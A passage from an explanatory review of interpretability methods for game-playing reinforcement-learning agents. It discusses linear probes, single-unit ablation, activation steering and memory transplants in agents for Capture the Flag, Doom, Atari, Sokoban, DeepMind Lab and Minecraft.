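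A decoder this powerful might instead succeed by learning patterns itself. Das and colleagues tested this for the SimCore agent using combinations of colour and shape that were absent from the decoder's training. For example, the decoder might be trained on blue cars and green tables, then tested on a blue table. It did somewhat worse on the new combinations but still far better than chance. The three explorers also ranked similarly in a simpler DeepMind Lab room, where the decoder had to name colours and SimCore again did best.

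These results are evidence against the idea that an agent must encode a lot about its surroundings to perform well. They are weaker evidence against the claim that policies rely on the concepts they need, because exploring does not require colours or shapes. An agent could use colour to recognise an object it had already visited, but the CPC|A agent explored well even though the decoder could not recover colours.

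Like the invented agent A, the SimCore agent may store information it never uses, because an auxiliary loss can put information into a hidden state whether or not the policy uses it.

### Positions and maps

Exploring requires some knowledge of the room's layout, and here encoding and skill are more closely linked. Das and colleagues recount that Guo and colleagues (2018), who introduced CPC|A, trained separate decoders for an agent's position and orientation. Gregor and colleagues (2019) did similar tests with SimCore and also reconstructed a top-down map of the surroundings from the agent's internal state. They found that the choice of predictive loss strongly affected how well a decoder could recover the position and the map. Their agents with predictive losses also navigated better.

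Das and colleagues also reconstructed top-down views, with smaller errors for their CPC|A agent than for the plain LSTM agent. CPC|A thus improved the encoding of the layout, which helps with exploration, but barely changed how well the decoder could name objects, which is not useful for exploring. The agent's rewards rose along with the layout information. We would expect this if the policy relied on the layout, but the predictive loss might also have improved the map and the exploration separately.

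### Atari agents that play well and probe badly

The clearest counterexample comes from 2D games. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 Atari games to find where each game stores facts such as object positions, the score and the number of lives. They then labelled every frame with the true values and trained linear probes to predict them.

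In an appendix, they probed the visual features of agents trained for 50 million frames. The average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27. A randomly initialised network scored 0.38 on the same recordings, and always guessing the most common value scored 0.11. The trained agents scored below the random network in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in one and beat it in one.

Individual games make the mismatch between encoding and skill especially plain:

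| Game | Agent's average game score | Probe F1, trained agent | Probe F1, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The Pong agent scored 21, which means it won every point, yet probes did no better on its features than on random ones. The Tennis agent lost more points than it won but had the highest probe score of any trained agent.

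The Pong agent cannot have been ignoring the ball, so the probes must have missed something that it used. Each probe had to predict the exact value of a stored number with up to 256 possible values, and a prediction that was off by one counted as wrong. An agent can play Pong with much less information. If its features contained only d, the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle, it could keep the paddle in line with the ball by moving up when d is positive and down when d is negative. But many pairs of heights give the same d, so a probe could not recover either height from it.

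Some of the other variables hardly matter for play. For example, a Boxing agent can land punches without tracking the clock. Averaging over all the variables therefore mixes those a policy might need with those it does not need.

The low scores also seem to count against the sceptics' argument that training has no reason to remove unused information, since training apparently made many facts harder to decode in these agents. A random network mixes the pixels together without favouring any of them, so much of the picture survives. A trained network strengthens whatever helps it choose actions, which may make the rest harder to decode. If the same happens in first-person agents, a concept that becomes easier to decode during training, as "my teammate holds the flag" did, was probably useful for at least one of the agent's training objectives.

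Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need investigation with other agents and policies. The probes also read visual features rather than the hidden state of a recurrent agent, so they do not show what an agent with memory would store. Still, the same paper gives another example of good encoding without skill at the game. An encoder that never received a reward and learned only to match parts of neighbouring frames averaged 0.62 on recordings of the trained agents' play.

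### When training changes both

Training alone can produce a strong correlation between encoding and skill. Suppose researchers save an agent at many stages of training and measure its probe score E and its skill S, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of training. If training is the only link between E and S, and the relationships are linear, then E and S will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

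The partial correlation estimates how closely E and S go together once the amount of training is held fixed:

(r<sub>ES</sub> − r<sub>ET</sub>r<sub>ST</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>ET</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>ST</sub>²)).

In this example, the partial correlation is (0.81 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0, so the correlation of 0.81 between E and S is no evidence that the agent uses the concept. If the correlation between E and S had been 0.95, the partial correlation would be about 0.74, and the amount of training alone could not explain the correlation.

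Comparing agents after equal amounts of training avoids this problem. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) does this for two agents that play Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. One agent had auxiliary losses for predicting the winner and the players' final ranks, and extra inputs specifying whose viewpoint to evaluate. It won 36.0% of games against the standard agent early in training and 75.3% later. Linear probes also recovered a little about the hidden cards from its internal state, with an R² of 0.076 for the total of the player's own cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. For the standard agent, the probes did worse than guessing the average.

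The stronger player encoded the hidden cards slightly better, but the probes succeeded only on the version of its state that included the viewpoint inputs, so the auxiliary losses may not be the only reason for the better encoding. Haile also switched these inputs off during play, and the intact agent won 81.1% of games against the altered one. This shows that the agent uses the viewpoint inputs, but it doesn't test whether the agent uses what it encodes about hidden cards.

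Even with equal training, one agent may happen to develop better visual features, which could improve both its probe scores and its play. A correlation across such agents can identify concepts worth testing, but it cannot rule out this shared cause.

A missing correlation can be easier to interpret than a positive one. If two agents play equally well and only one has a decodable concept, agents can evidently play at that level without encoding the concept in a form the probe can read. The agent that encodes it might still use it, perhaps to reach the same score in a different way.

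An auxiliary loss gives stronger causal evidence than a correlation because the researcher decides which agent receives it. In Lample and Chaplot's comparison, training the agent to predict whether enemies were in view very probably caused the better play. To test whether the benefit was specific to enemies, a researcher could train a third agent to predict whether a particular kind of pillar is in view, since ViZDoom can label harmless scenery as easily as enemies. If this agent's play improved as much, the gain would come from better vision in general. If it didn't improve, learning about enemies in particular must have caused the gain, though the policy might be responding to an enemy's position or size rather than to its presence.

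## Whether single units that track a concept matter to behaviour

When a single unit tracks a concept, as the FTW agent's teammate unit does, it is easier to test whether the agent relies on it, because a researcher can hold that unit's activation fixed and watch how the agent plays. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report such a test. The closest evidence from a first-person game comes from Doom, where researchers labelled individual units in one agent and switched off half the memory of another.

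### Reading single units in a Doom agent

Jaunet and colleagues used DRLViz to inspect a 128-unit agent that must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere", in that order. The walls, the items and the agent are placed at random in each episode. The agent gains 0.5 points for each correct item, and loses 0.25 for each wrong one and 0.0001 for every step. An episode lasts at most 525 steps.

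DRLViz draws the hidden state as a heat map, with a row for each unit and a column for each step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. Users can view the map alongside a replay of what the agent saw, and sort the rows by criteria such as how much each unit changes over a chosen period.

Three specialists in deep reinforcement learning, from two laboratories, each used the tool for 35 minutes on recordings of the agent's play. One of them had designed both the agent and the task, and had helped to design the tool. This expert noticed two units that were near zero for almost all of the episode before the agent collected the health pack, and active afterwards while it searched for the soul-sphere. The expert took them for flags meaning "health pack collected", which would lead the agent to move on to the last item. However, both units became active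 four steps before the agent collected the health pack, so they cannot be purely a record of the collection. They may instead respond to a health pack at very close range and then hold their value.

Another expert found a unit that became active when the health pack first came into view and switched off once the agent had collected both the red armour and the health pack. The expert interpreted the unit as "health pack seen", but that description was still true after the unit switched off, so "health pack seen and still to collect" fits better.

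The experts concluded that the agent works on one item at a time and stores which items it has collected, not where it saw the others. The "health pack seen" unit does not quite fit this conclusion, because it was active before the agent needed the health pack.

### How a label fails

The third expert's unit shows how quickly a label can break down. The expert began with one episode, then checked others:

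| Situation | Unit's value | Expert's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Red armour in view at the start | Negative until the green armour comes into view, then positive to the end | Green armour seen |
| No armour in view at the start | Near zero | Any armour seen |
| Green armour in view from the start | Positive throughout | Any armour seen |
| Green armour collected, red armour still in view | Still positive | Also green armour collected |

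Each label fitted the episodes the expert had looked at so far. A different reading fits all four rows, in which the unit is near zero before the agent has seen any armour, negative when it has seen only the red one, and positive once it has seen the green one. This is only a guess from a few episodes, and the next one could contradict it too.

If this reading is right, a one-split classifier with its threshold a little above zero would identify "green armour seen" perfectly in these episodes, but it would not reveal that negative values and values near zero mean different things. Setting the unit to zero would also not be neutral, because that is its value when the agent has seen no armour.

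Checking several episodes also guards against coincidence. Suppose each of 128 units switches once, at a random step, in a 500-step episode. The chance that a given unit switches within five steps of some event is 11/500, or 2.2%, so about three units will match that event by chance. If the units switch independently in each episode, the expected number that match in both of two episodes is 128 × 0.022², or about 0.06.

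Jaunet and colleagues offer the experts' interpretations as hypotheses to test outside DRLViz. The "health pack collected" interpretation would be easy to test by intervention. If the policy relies on those two units, forcing them to their active values at the start should make the agent go to the soul-sphere too early, which would kill it. Holding them near zero after the agent has collected the health pack should make it ignore the soul-sphere, even though it is the only item left.

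### Removing half the memory

Jaunet and colleagues did carry out an ablation, but on a different agent and an easier task. This agent had 512 memory units and survived by collecting health packs while avoiding poison. The researchers ranked the units by total activity over time,

A<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> |h<sub>t,i</sub>|,

where h<sub>t,i</sub> is the value of unit i at step t. They kept the top half and multiplied the rest by zero during play. The averages over 100 episodes hardly changed:

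| | Full memory | Half memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 503.98 | 493.92 |
| Health packs collected | 37.56 | 37.88 |
| Poison collected | 4.28 | 4.66 |
| Health | 81.47 | 81.61 |

The agent with half its memory survived 2% fewer steps and picked up 9% more poison. The table gives no measure of spread, so either difference could be due to chance. If this task had the same 525-step limit as the other one, the full agent survived for 96% of the maximum, which leaves little room to see what memory contributes to survival.

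Jaunet and colleagues hypothesize that at least 256 of the units are not essential. Some may do nothing, while others may duplicate information held elsewhere. If the network stores "a health pack is behind me" in two units, one in each half, removing either half could leave behaviour unchanged even though the policy relies on the concept. Behaviour would also stay the same if the agent never used the concept, so an unchanged result doesn't distinguish the two cases.

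Ranking units by activity also has little to do with the concepts they track. Over 500 steps, a unit that always stays at 0.9 has a total activity of 450, although it gives the policy no information about the current situation. A unit that goes from 0 to 1 for 20 steps when the agent is about to touch poison has a total of 20. The procedure would keep the constant unit and probably discard the poison unit. Ranking by change, another of DRLViz's sorting options, would reverse the order, since the constant unit never changes.

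Jaunet and colleagues argue that a unit's activity is a guide to its influence, because modern training methods make it very unlikely that an unused feature would be highly active. Even if they are right, a quiet unit could still be important. Nobody had established what the removed units tracked, so the ablation doesn't show whether the agent relies on any particular concept. It does show that this agent can do this task about equally well with half its memory removed.

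The team also built an interactive web page where visitors can switch off chosen units in a smaller Doom agent with 32 memory units. The program multiplies the hidden state by a mask of ones and zeros before each decision, so the agent needs no retraining. With some masks, the agent hesitates, runs in circles or bumps into walls that it would have avoided with its full memory. These mistakes are more informative than an average survival time because they suggest what the missing units were for. To test a concept this way, one would mask the units that track it and predict the resulting mistake in advance.

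### Selective units in image classifiers

Two of the people who wrote the Capture the Flag paper, Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz, had recently studied whether selective units matter in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>).

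Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

The researchers then clamped units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose. If selective units mattered more, removing them would raise the loss more. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In one that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relationship, and later layers showed none.

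Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same photographs and found that the five that did best on new images were less affected by losing units than the five that did worst. The FTW agent plays well on maps it has never seen, so if the pattern carries over to game agents, FTW should not depend heavily on any single unit.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

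Selectivity also predicted how much removing a unit would lower accuracy on the class it affected most. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, whereas removing random units made a negligible difference.

This reply matters for games because a win rate averages over thousands of decisions, and whether a teammate has the flag may affect only a few of them. Removing the teammate unit could change those decisions without much affecting how often the agent wins.

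### Training a network to do without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object to relying on single-unit ablation at all. They argue that ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that was present during training, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units. It can also miss a property that several units share. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work in which removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while removing many together suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

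Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training. They minimised

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity,

so a negative α penalises selective units and a positive α encourages them. With α = −1 in a network that classifies everyday images, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2% in accuracy. Encouraging selectivity did harm, and at α = 5 the first network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

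A network could avoid the penalty by spreading the same information over combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units and found that these had also become less selective.

Classifiers evidently don't need highly selective units to do well, but a network that already has such a unit may still use it. If a new FTW agent trained with a similar penalty played as well as the original, we would know that strong play is possible without a dedicated teammate unit, but not whether the original agent relies on its own.

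*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters for learning early in training. A selective unit could therefore be left over from a period when it was useful. That explanation fits the teammate unit poorly, because the unit emerged about 200,000 games into a 450,000-game run.

### Why a game agent might differ

Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results cover only image classifiers, and there are reasons to expect different results in a recurrent game agent. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, which are the outputs the network is trained to produce, and they leave open whether their findings extend to other features. "My teammate holds the flag" is an intermediate fact that could affect many different actions, rather than an output of the FTW agent.

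A recurrent agent also has to remember some facts over time. A single LSTM cell is a convenient place to store a yes-or-no fact because it has its own gates, whereas storing the fact as a pattern across many cells requires their gates to be coordinated. An image classifier processes each picture separately, so this reason for giving a fact its own unit doesn't apply.

But a recurrent network can have a very selective unit without clearly depending on it. Leavitt and Morcos discuss an LSTM trained to predict text, in which one unit tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. When other researchers removed that unit, the effects on performance were ambiguous.

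Recent results from other networks are mixed. In a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles, certain units respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an ablation on 1,000 boards that each had two such cells. Replacing the unit or units for one cell with their average values lowered the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59, while the model's preference for the correct digit in the other cell rose slightly. The second cell is a good control because it is on the same board at the same moment, so the result shows that these units affect the model's choice specifically in the cell they track.

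*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent that played at expert level with only three active units in one layer. The activity of one of these units barely distinguished moments when the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still, yet removing that unit cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4.

According to the paper, this unit mainly encodes the value estimate, which shares the layer with the policy. This doesn't fully explain why the agent plays worse without the unit, because an agent of this type doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions during play. The policy must also depend on the unit, presumably in combination with the other two. A search for units that separate one action from another would have missed this unit.

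Removing a single unit from a language model can have almost no effect even when the feature it tracks matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that switching off a readable unit barely changed the model's next-word predictions. The paper attributes this to training spreading each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature from all of them together.

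*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also studies single units in game agents, but its test changes the game state rather than the unit. When the researchers moved a simulated spacecraft from the right of its landing pad to the left, the activation of a unit that tracks this position fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent landing the craft switched from its left engine to its main one. The paper treats this as evidence that the unit's concept explains the action. The result is good evidence that position affects both the unit and the action, but the action might have changed even with the unit fixed, because the rest of the network also received the new position.

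### The comparison with concept cells

Neuroscientists have faced the same question for much longer. For decades, their standard way of studying the brain was to record how single neurons respond to different stimuli, and Leavitt and Morcos note that this led to several Nobel Prizes. They also cite newer experiments that cast doubt on whether a population of neurons needs selective neurons to represent something accurately. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) connects this debate to the classifier results, in which units critical to the computation were as likely to respond ambiguously as clearly.

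Jaderberg and colleagues compare the teammate unit to a concept cell on the basis of what it responds to. A concept cell responds consistently to different pictures of the same thing. To match this, the teammate unit would have to respond the same way whether the agent sees its teammate carrying the flag or learns about it from the status display. Even that would not show whether or how the unit affects the agent's behaviour.

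*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends studying single neurons on more limited grounds. It argues that biological constraints can both restrict the algorithms a brain might use and shape how individual neurons respond, so those responses can reveal which algorithm the brain uses. The gates of an LSTM might be such a constraint. If they favour storing a lasting fact in one cell, a unit that switches on when the teammate picks up the flag and stays on is a clue to how the network remembers. Unlike most neuroscientists, researchers with access to the network can test this by fixing that unit's value exactly and leaving everything else intact.

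### An ablation for the teammate unit

The test should begin with a behaviour that differs depending on whether the teammate has the flag, because without such a difference there is nothing for the unit to explain. For example, recordings of the intact agent might show that it is waiting in the opponents' base 60% of the time five seconds after its teammate picks up the flag, but 20% of the time in otherwise similar moments when the teammate doesn't have the flag.

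The researcher would then let the agent play new games. Each time the teammate picked up the flag, the researcher would randomly either leave the unit alone or clamp it until the teammate captured or dropped the flag. The clamped value should be the unit's usual value in similar moments when the teammate has no flag. Zero is a poor choice because the unit might never take that value, or the value might mean something else.

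In a standard LSTM, the rest of the network receives a unit's output, h<sub>i</sub>, but not the cell value behind it. Clamping h<sub>i</sub> therefore blocks the unit's influence, and the unit recovers once the clamp is removed. If the unit belongs to the FTW agent's slow LSTM, the clamp's effect reaches the policy only through the fast one, so the researcher should measure behaviour over several seconds.

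Suppose the clamped agent waits in the opponents' base 28% of the time. The share of the natural difference that the clamp removes is

(0.60 − 0.28) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.8,

or 80%. If the teammate picks up the flag eight times a game, 100 games would give about 400 pick-ups in each condition. The standard error of the difference between 60% and 28% would then be about 3 percentage points, treating the pick-ups as independent, so an effect this large would be unmistakable.

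Three controls would make the result much easier to interpret:

- Clamp randomly chosen units, shifting them by a similar amount. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses randomly selected units as a control when it sets units in a recurrent network to zero.
- Follow the Sudoku design by looking at moments when an opponent also has the agent's flag. Clamping the teammate unit should change whether the agent waits for the next flag, but not whether it chases the opponent.
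- Train a new probe for "my teammate holds the flag" on the hidden state while the clamp is on, to find out whether the concept is still decodable from other units.

The main outcomes would mean different things:

| Result of clamping the unit | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The agent behaves much more as if its teammate had no flag, and the controls show no similar effect | The policy relies on the concept, and this unit carries much of the information it uses |
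| Behaviour stays the same, and the new probe still succeeds | Inconclusive, because the policy may use other units that carry the same information |
| Behaviour stays the same, and the new probe falls to its baseline | Good evidence that the policy does not rely on the concept for this behaviour, unless it uses a form the probe cannot read |
| The value estimate changes, but actions do not | The unit helps predict reward, and there is no sign that the policy relies on it |
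| The agent plays worse in general, for example by bumping into walls | The unit has other functions, or the clamp has put the network in an unfamiliar state |
| Behaviour changes in a consistent way that has nothing to do with the teammate's flag | The label is wrong or incomplete, as with the armour unit |

The 2026 study of recurrent networks also blocks a unit's connections back into the recurrent network while leaving its connections to the output intact. If the teammate unit is in the fast LSTM and is found to matter to behaviour, the same test would help show whether it matters mainly because it affects the current action or because it preserves the fact for later steps.

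The inconclusive outcome is quite likely, because the status display may let the network recover the flag's status at every step, even when one unit is clamped. The researcher could then clamp more units, starting with those that contribute most to the new probe, and retrain the probe each time until it did no better than its baseline. If the agent still waited for the next flag at its usual rate, other linearly readable copies of the flag's status could no longer explain why its behaviour hadn't changed.

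## Whether changing the encoded concept changes the agent's actions

Few of the FTW agent's concepts have a selective unit to clamp, so testing most of them would require changing many hidden-state values at once. A researcher could use a probe to estimate which values to change and by how much. If the policy relies on the concept "I have the flag", an edit that reverses the probe's prediction should change where the agent goes.

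Researchers have changed encoded concepts in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In the closest tests in 3D worlds, researchers swapped goals, transplanted memories and steered a Minecraft agent.

### Three ways to edit a concept

Take a hidden state with three values, h = (0.8, −0.2, 0.5), and a probe for "I have the flag" with weights w = (2, 0, 1) and constant b = −1. The probe's score is

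w·h + b = 1.6 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1,

and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75, so the probe gives a 75% chance that the agent has the flag.

The first kind of edit pushes h along the probe's direction, which researchers often call steering. Adding kw to h changes the score by k‖w‖², where ‖w‖² = 2² + 0² + 1² = 5. To move the score from 1.1 to −1.1, k must be −2.2/5 = −0.44:

h′ = h − 0.44w = (−0.08, −0.2, 0.06).

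The new probability is 0.25. This is the smallest change to h that lowers the score this far, because moving h at right angles to w does not affect the score.

Erasing by projection instead removes the whole part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w = h − 0.42w = (−0.04, −0.2, 0.08).

Now w·h′ is 0, so the score is b, or −1. The same happens to every other hidden state, so the probe outputs 27% whether or not the agent has the flag. A policy that relies on the concept may respond to this value as "no flag", so the value isn't neutral. Setting w·h to its average over the recordings is fairer. If that average is 1, the edit in this example becomes h − 0.22w, and the probe outputs 50% for every hidden state.

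A third option is to swap in the hidden state from a matched episode, in which the agent is in the same place with the same view but does not have the flag. Suppose that state is h* = (0.1, −0.3, 0.4). The researcher can swap the whole state or only the part along w:

| Edit | Hidden state | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Push by −0.44w | (−0.08, −0.2, 0.06) | −1.1 | 0.25 |
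| Erase to zero | (−0.04, −0.2, 0.08) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Erase to the average | (0.36, −0.2, 0.28) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Swap the whole state | (0.1, −0.3, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Swap only the part along w | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | −0.4 | 0.40 |

A full swap doesn't need a probe, and it uses a state that the network has produced. But it also carries over every other difference between the two episodes, such as the agent's health. In an LSTM, the researcher has to swap both the cell values and the outputs, because both feed into the next step.

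*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a task in which each state has a visible part and one hidden bit, so two states can match exactly except for that bit. The rules of the task determine what should follow from each state, so the correct behaviour after an edit is known in advance. In Capture the Flag, the visible part would be the agent's position and view, and the hidden bit would be flag possession.

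In all these edits, the convincing measurement is what the network does next. The change in the probe's score follows arithmetically from the edit, so it is not evidence about the policy. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) pushed a vision-language model's internal state along the axis of a probe for object positions, then checked whether the probe's predicted position shifted. The paper presents this as its strongest causal evidence that the model uses the probed information. But it fitted the probe and made the edit at the same layer, so the push would shift the prediction almost by definition.

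### Editing an agent's plans in Sokoban

Two studies edited the same type of recurrent Sokoban agent and measured its actions. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, and some wrong pushes make the level unsolvable. Its hidden state has three layers, each with a separate set of values for each square of the board. For each square, the probes predict which way the agent will next move there or next push a box from there. These concepts describe the agent's own future actions, but the edits work as they would for a game-state concept.

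*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used 200 handmade levels for each of two tests. Every level had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one that also worked. At every step, the researchers pushed the cell values for squares on the short route towards "never", meaning that the agent, or a box, would not use a square again. They also pushed the values for one square towards the direction that starts the longer route, until the agent or box had taken that step. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route.

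As a control, they used random vectors of similar length to the probe's:

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vector | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vector | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were surprisingly effective, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success also varied widely between vectors, so testing only one could give a misleading baseline.

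Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. They made the smallest change that brings the probe's score up to a target α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²,

where p holds the probe's weights. For the directions they did not want, they set the scores to zero, which in effect erases those directions by projection.

The other study added the same vector every time, whereas this formula computes the size of the push from the current state. In the worked example, a fixed push of −0.44w lowers every score by 2.2. A state with a score of 4 would drop to 1.8, and the probe would still give an 86% chance that the agent has the flag. On the difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues saw an effect only with the computed push.

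The two studies got very different results for nearly the same concept. Edits to the agent's own direction worked more than 90% of the time on the handmade levels but only 7.1% on the difficult ones, although a probe could predict that direction with an F1 score of 72 out of 100. The most successful edits in the second study, which changed the direction of a box, worked about half the time.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies tested the edits. The handmade levels always offered another workable route, and the researchers edited several squares repeatedly. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and the new direction was often a bad move. Edits that would get a box stuck seemed less likely to change their agent's actions.

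To allow for this, they also tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any worked. The success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. However, three independent attempts at the original rates would succeed at least once 87% of the time for boxes and 20% for the agent, so the rise alone does not show that bad moves caused the failures.

When the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually found and followed a better one. They suspect the values for other squares still contradicted the edit. Strong edits made the agent act at random, while weak ones had no effect, so they searched for the edit strength α that worked best for each probe.

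A low success rate can mean that the policy ignores the concept or that the test was poor. In a good test, the agent has a reasonable alternative action available, and the edit covers enough of the places where the network stores the concept.

### Swapping the goal in DeepMind Lab

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest thing to a state swap in a first-person agent. The agent searches a square arena in DeepMind Lab for an unmarked goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns 10 points, reappears at a random place and has to find its way back to the goal.

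One part of the network tracks the agent's location. The researchers trained it using the agent's true locations, and some of its units came to resemble grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. When the agent reaches the goal, the network saves this part's activity as a "goal code". At every later step, the LSTM that chooses actions receives both the goal code and that part's current activity.

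The researchers replaced the goal code with one from a random location elsewhere in the arena. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there. Its behaviour therefore matched the content of the edit. Merely disturbing the agent might have made it wander or stop, but would have been very unlikely to send it to that location.

The test was also much easier than a test of a fact in the FTW agent's memory. The goal code has its own input to the LSTM, so Banino and colleagues didn't need a probe to find it, and the next frame couldn't overwrite it. They also decoded the goal's distance and direction from the LSTM's hidden state, but the swap changed an input to the LSTM and didn't edit those quantities directly.

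They also silenced the quarter of the goal code's units that most resembled grid cells. The agent then averaged 126.1 points per episode (about 13 visits to the goal), compared with 152.5 (about 15 visits) when they silenced a random quarter. They attribute the modest difference to the agent's training. They had trained it with incomplete goal codes so that a missing quarter would not be completely unfamiliar, but this also gave it a chance to learn to manage without those units.

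### Transplanting a memory

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues transplanted entire hidden states. Their agents move through 3D copies of real houses without a camera. At each step, an agent receives only the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading. It learns about walls by bumping into them.

The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses. Their path efficiency relative to the shortest route was 62.9%, counting failed attempts as zero. The researchers then used an agent's final LSTM state as the starting memory of a second agent on the same journey. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, and it skipped detours the first had made. It did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start.

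In two controls, second agents began with either a blank memory or one that an untrained network had built along the same path. They were 13 points less efficient than second agents given the transplanted memory, but at about 72% they were still well above the first agent. The transplanted memory therefore accounts for about 13 of the 22 points, and the rest must come from something else.

The researchers trained the second agent to use these memories, so it is in effect a probe that outputs a route instead of a label. Its success shows that the first agent's memory contains enough information to find shortcuts, but not that the first agent's policy used that information.

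Wijmans and colleagues also tested the original agent by rebuilding its hidden state from only its last k observations. With k = 1 it almost never reached the goal, and its performance improved until k reached about 1,000. The policy evidently relies on information from hundreds of steps earlier, although this test does not identify what that information is. Agents trained with a memory of 256 steps also performed worse than the full agent, so unfamiliar hidden states probably do not fully explain why the original agent did worse with ashortened memory.

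Their collision probe would allow a more specific test. A linear classifier applied to the agent's memory was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, and 96% accurate using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 values. A researcher could hold those ten values at their usual "no collision" levels when the agent hits a wall. If the policy relies on them, the agent should keep trying to walk forward.

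The results may not carry over to agents that can see. Wijmans and colleagues did not find convincing evidence that a map could be decoded from the memory of agents with depth cameras. They suspect that sight allows simpler solutions, and a status display could do the same in Capture the Flag.

### Steering a Minecraft agent

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) steered VPT (Video PreTraining), an agent that sees a full game world, Minecraft, in the first person. It learned from 70,000 hours of human play and then from reinforcement learning. It has 250 million parameters and a memory of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. It uses a transformer rather than an LSTM, and draws on stored information about earlier frames through attention.

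The researchers recorded one layer's activity for a picture of a tree and a picture of an empty field. They then added three times the difference to the same layer during play:

h′ = h + 3(h<sub>tree</sub> − h<sub>field</sub>).

When researchers added to the agent's encoding of the concept "there is a tree in front of me", the agent kept punching the air even when there were no trees around. When they subtracted the same amount instead, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. Both changes are what one would expect if the agent relies on this concept.

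These results also fit a simpler explanation. VPT almost always punches when it is in front of a tree, so the difference between the two states may include a signal to punch, and adding that signal would have the same effect without any concept of a tree. The difference also came from a single pair of pictures, and the researchers do not describe a control with a random vector of the same size.

The agent's category might also differ from the human one. When the researchers placed a stationary villager wearing brown clothes under leaves, VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. If the vector encodes a concept, that concept may be closer to "something brown under leaves".

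Steering also left the agent unable to do tasks it had previously managed. The researchers tried multipliers from 1 to 10, and 3 worked best. Their method had a precedent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), where adding a "top-right vector" often seemed to draw an agent towards the top-right corner of a maze.

In a separate experiment, Jucys and colleagues zeroed each of 8,192 attention outputs in turn, at each of 300 recorded frames. The edits changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, and had almost no effect when that probability was already near 0% or 100%.

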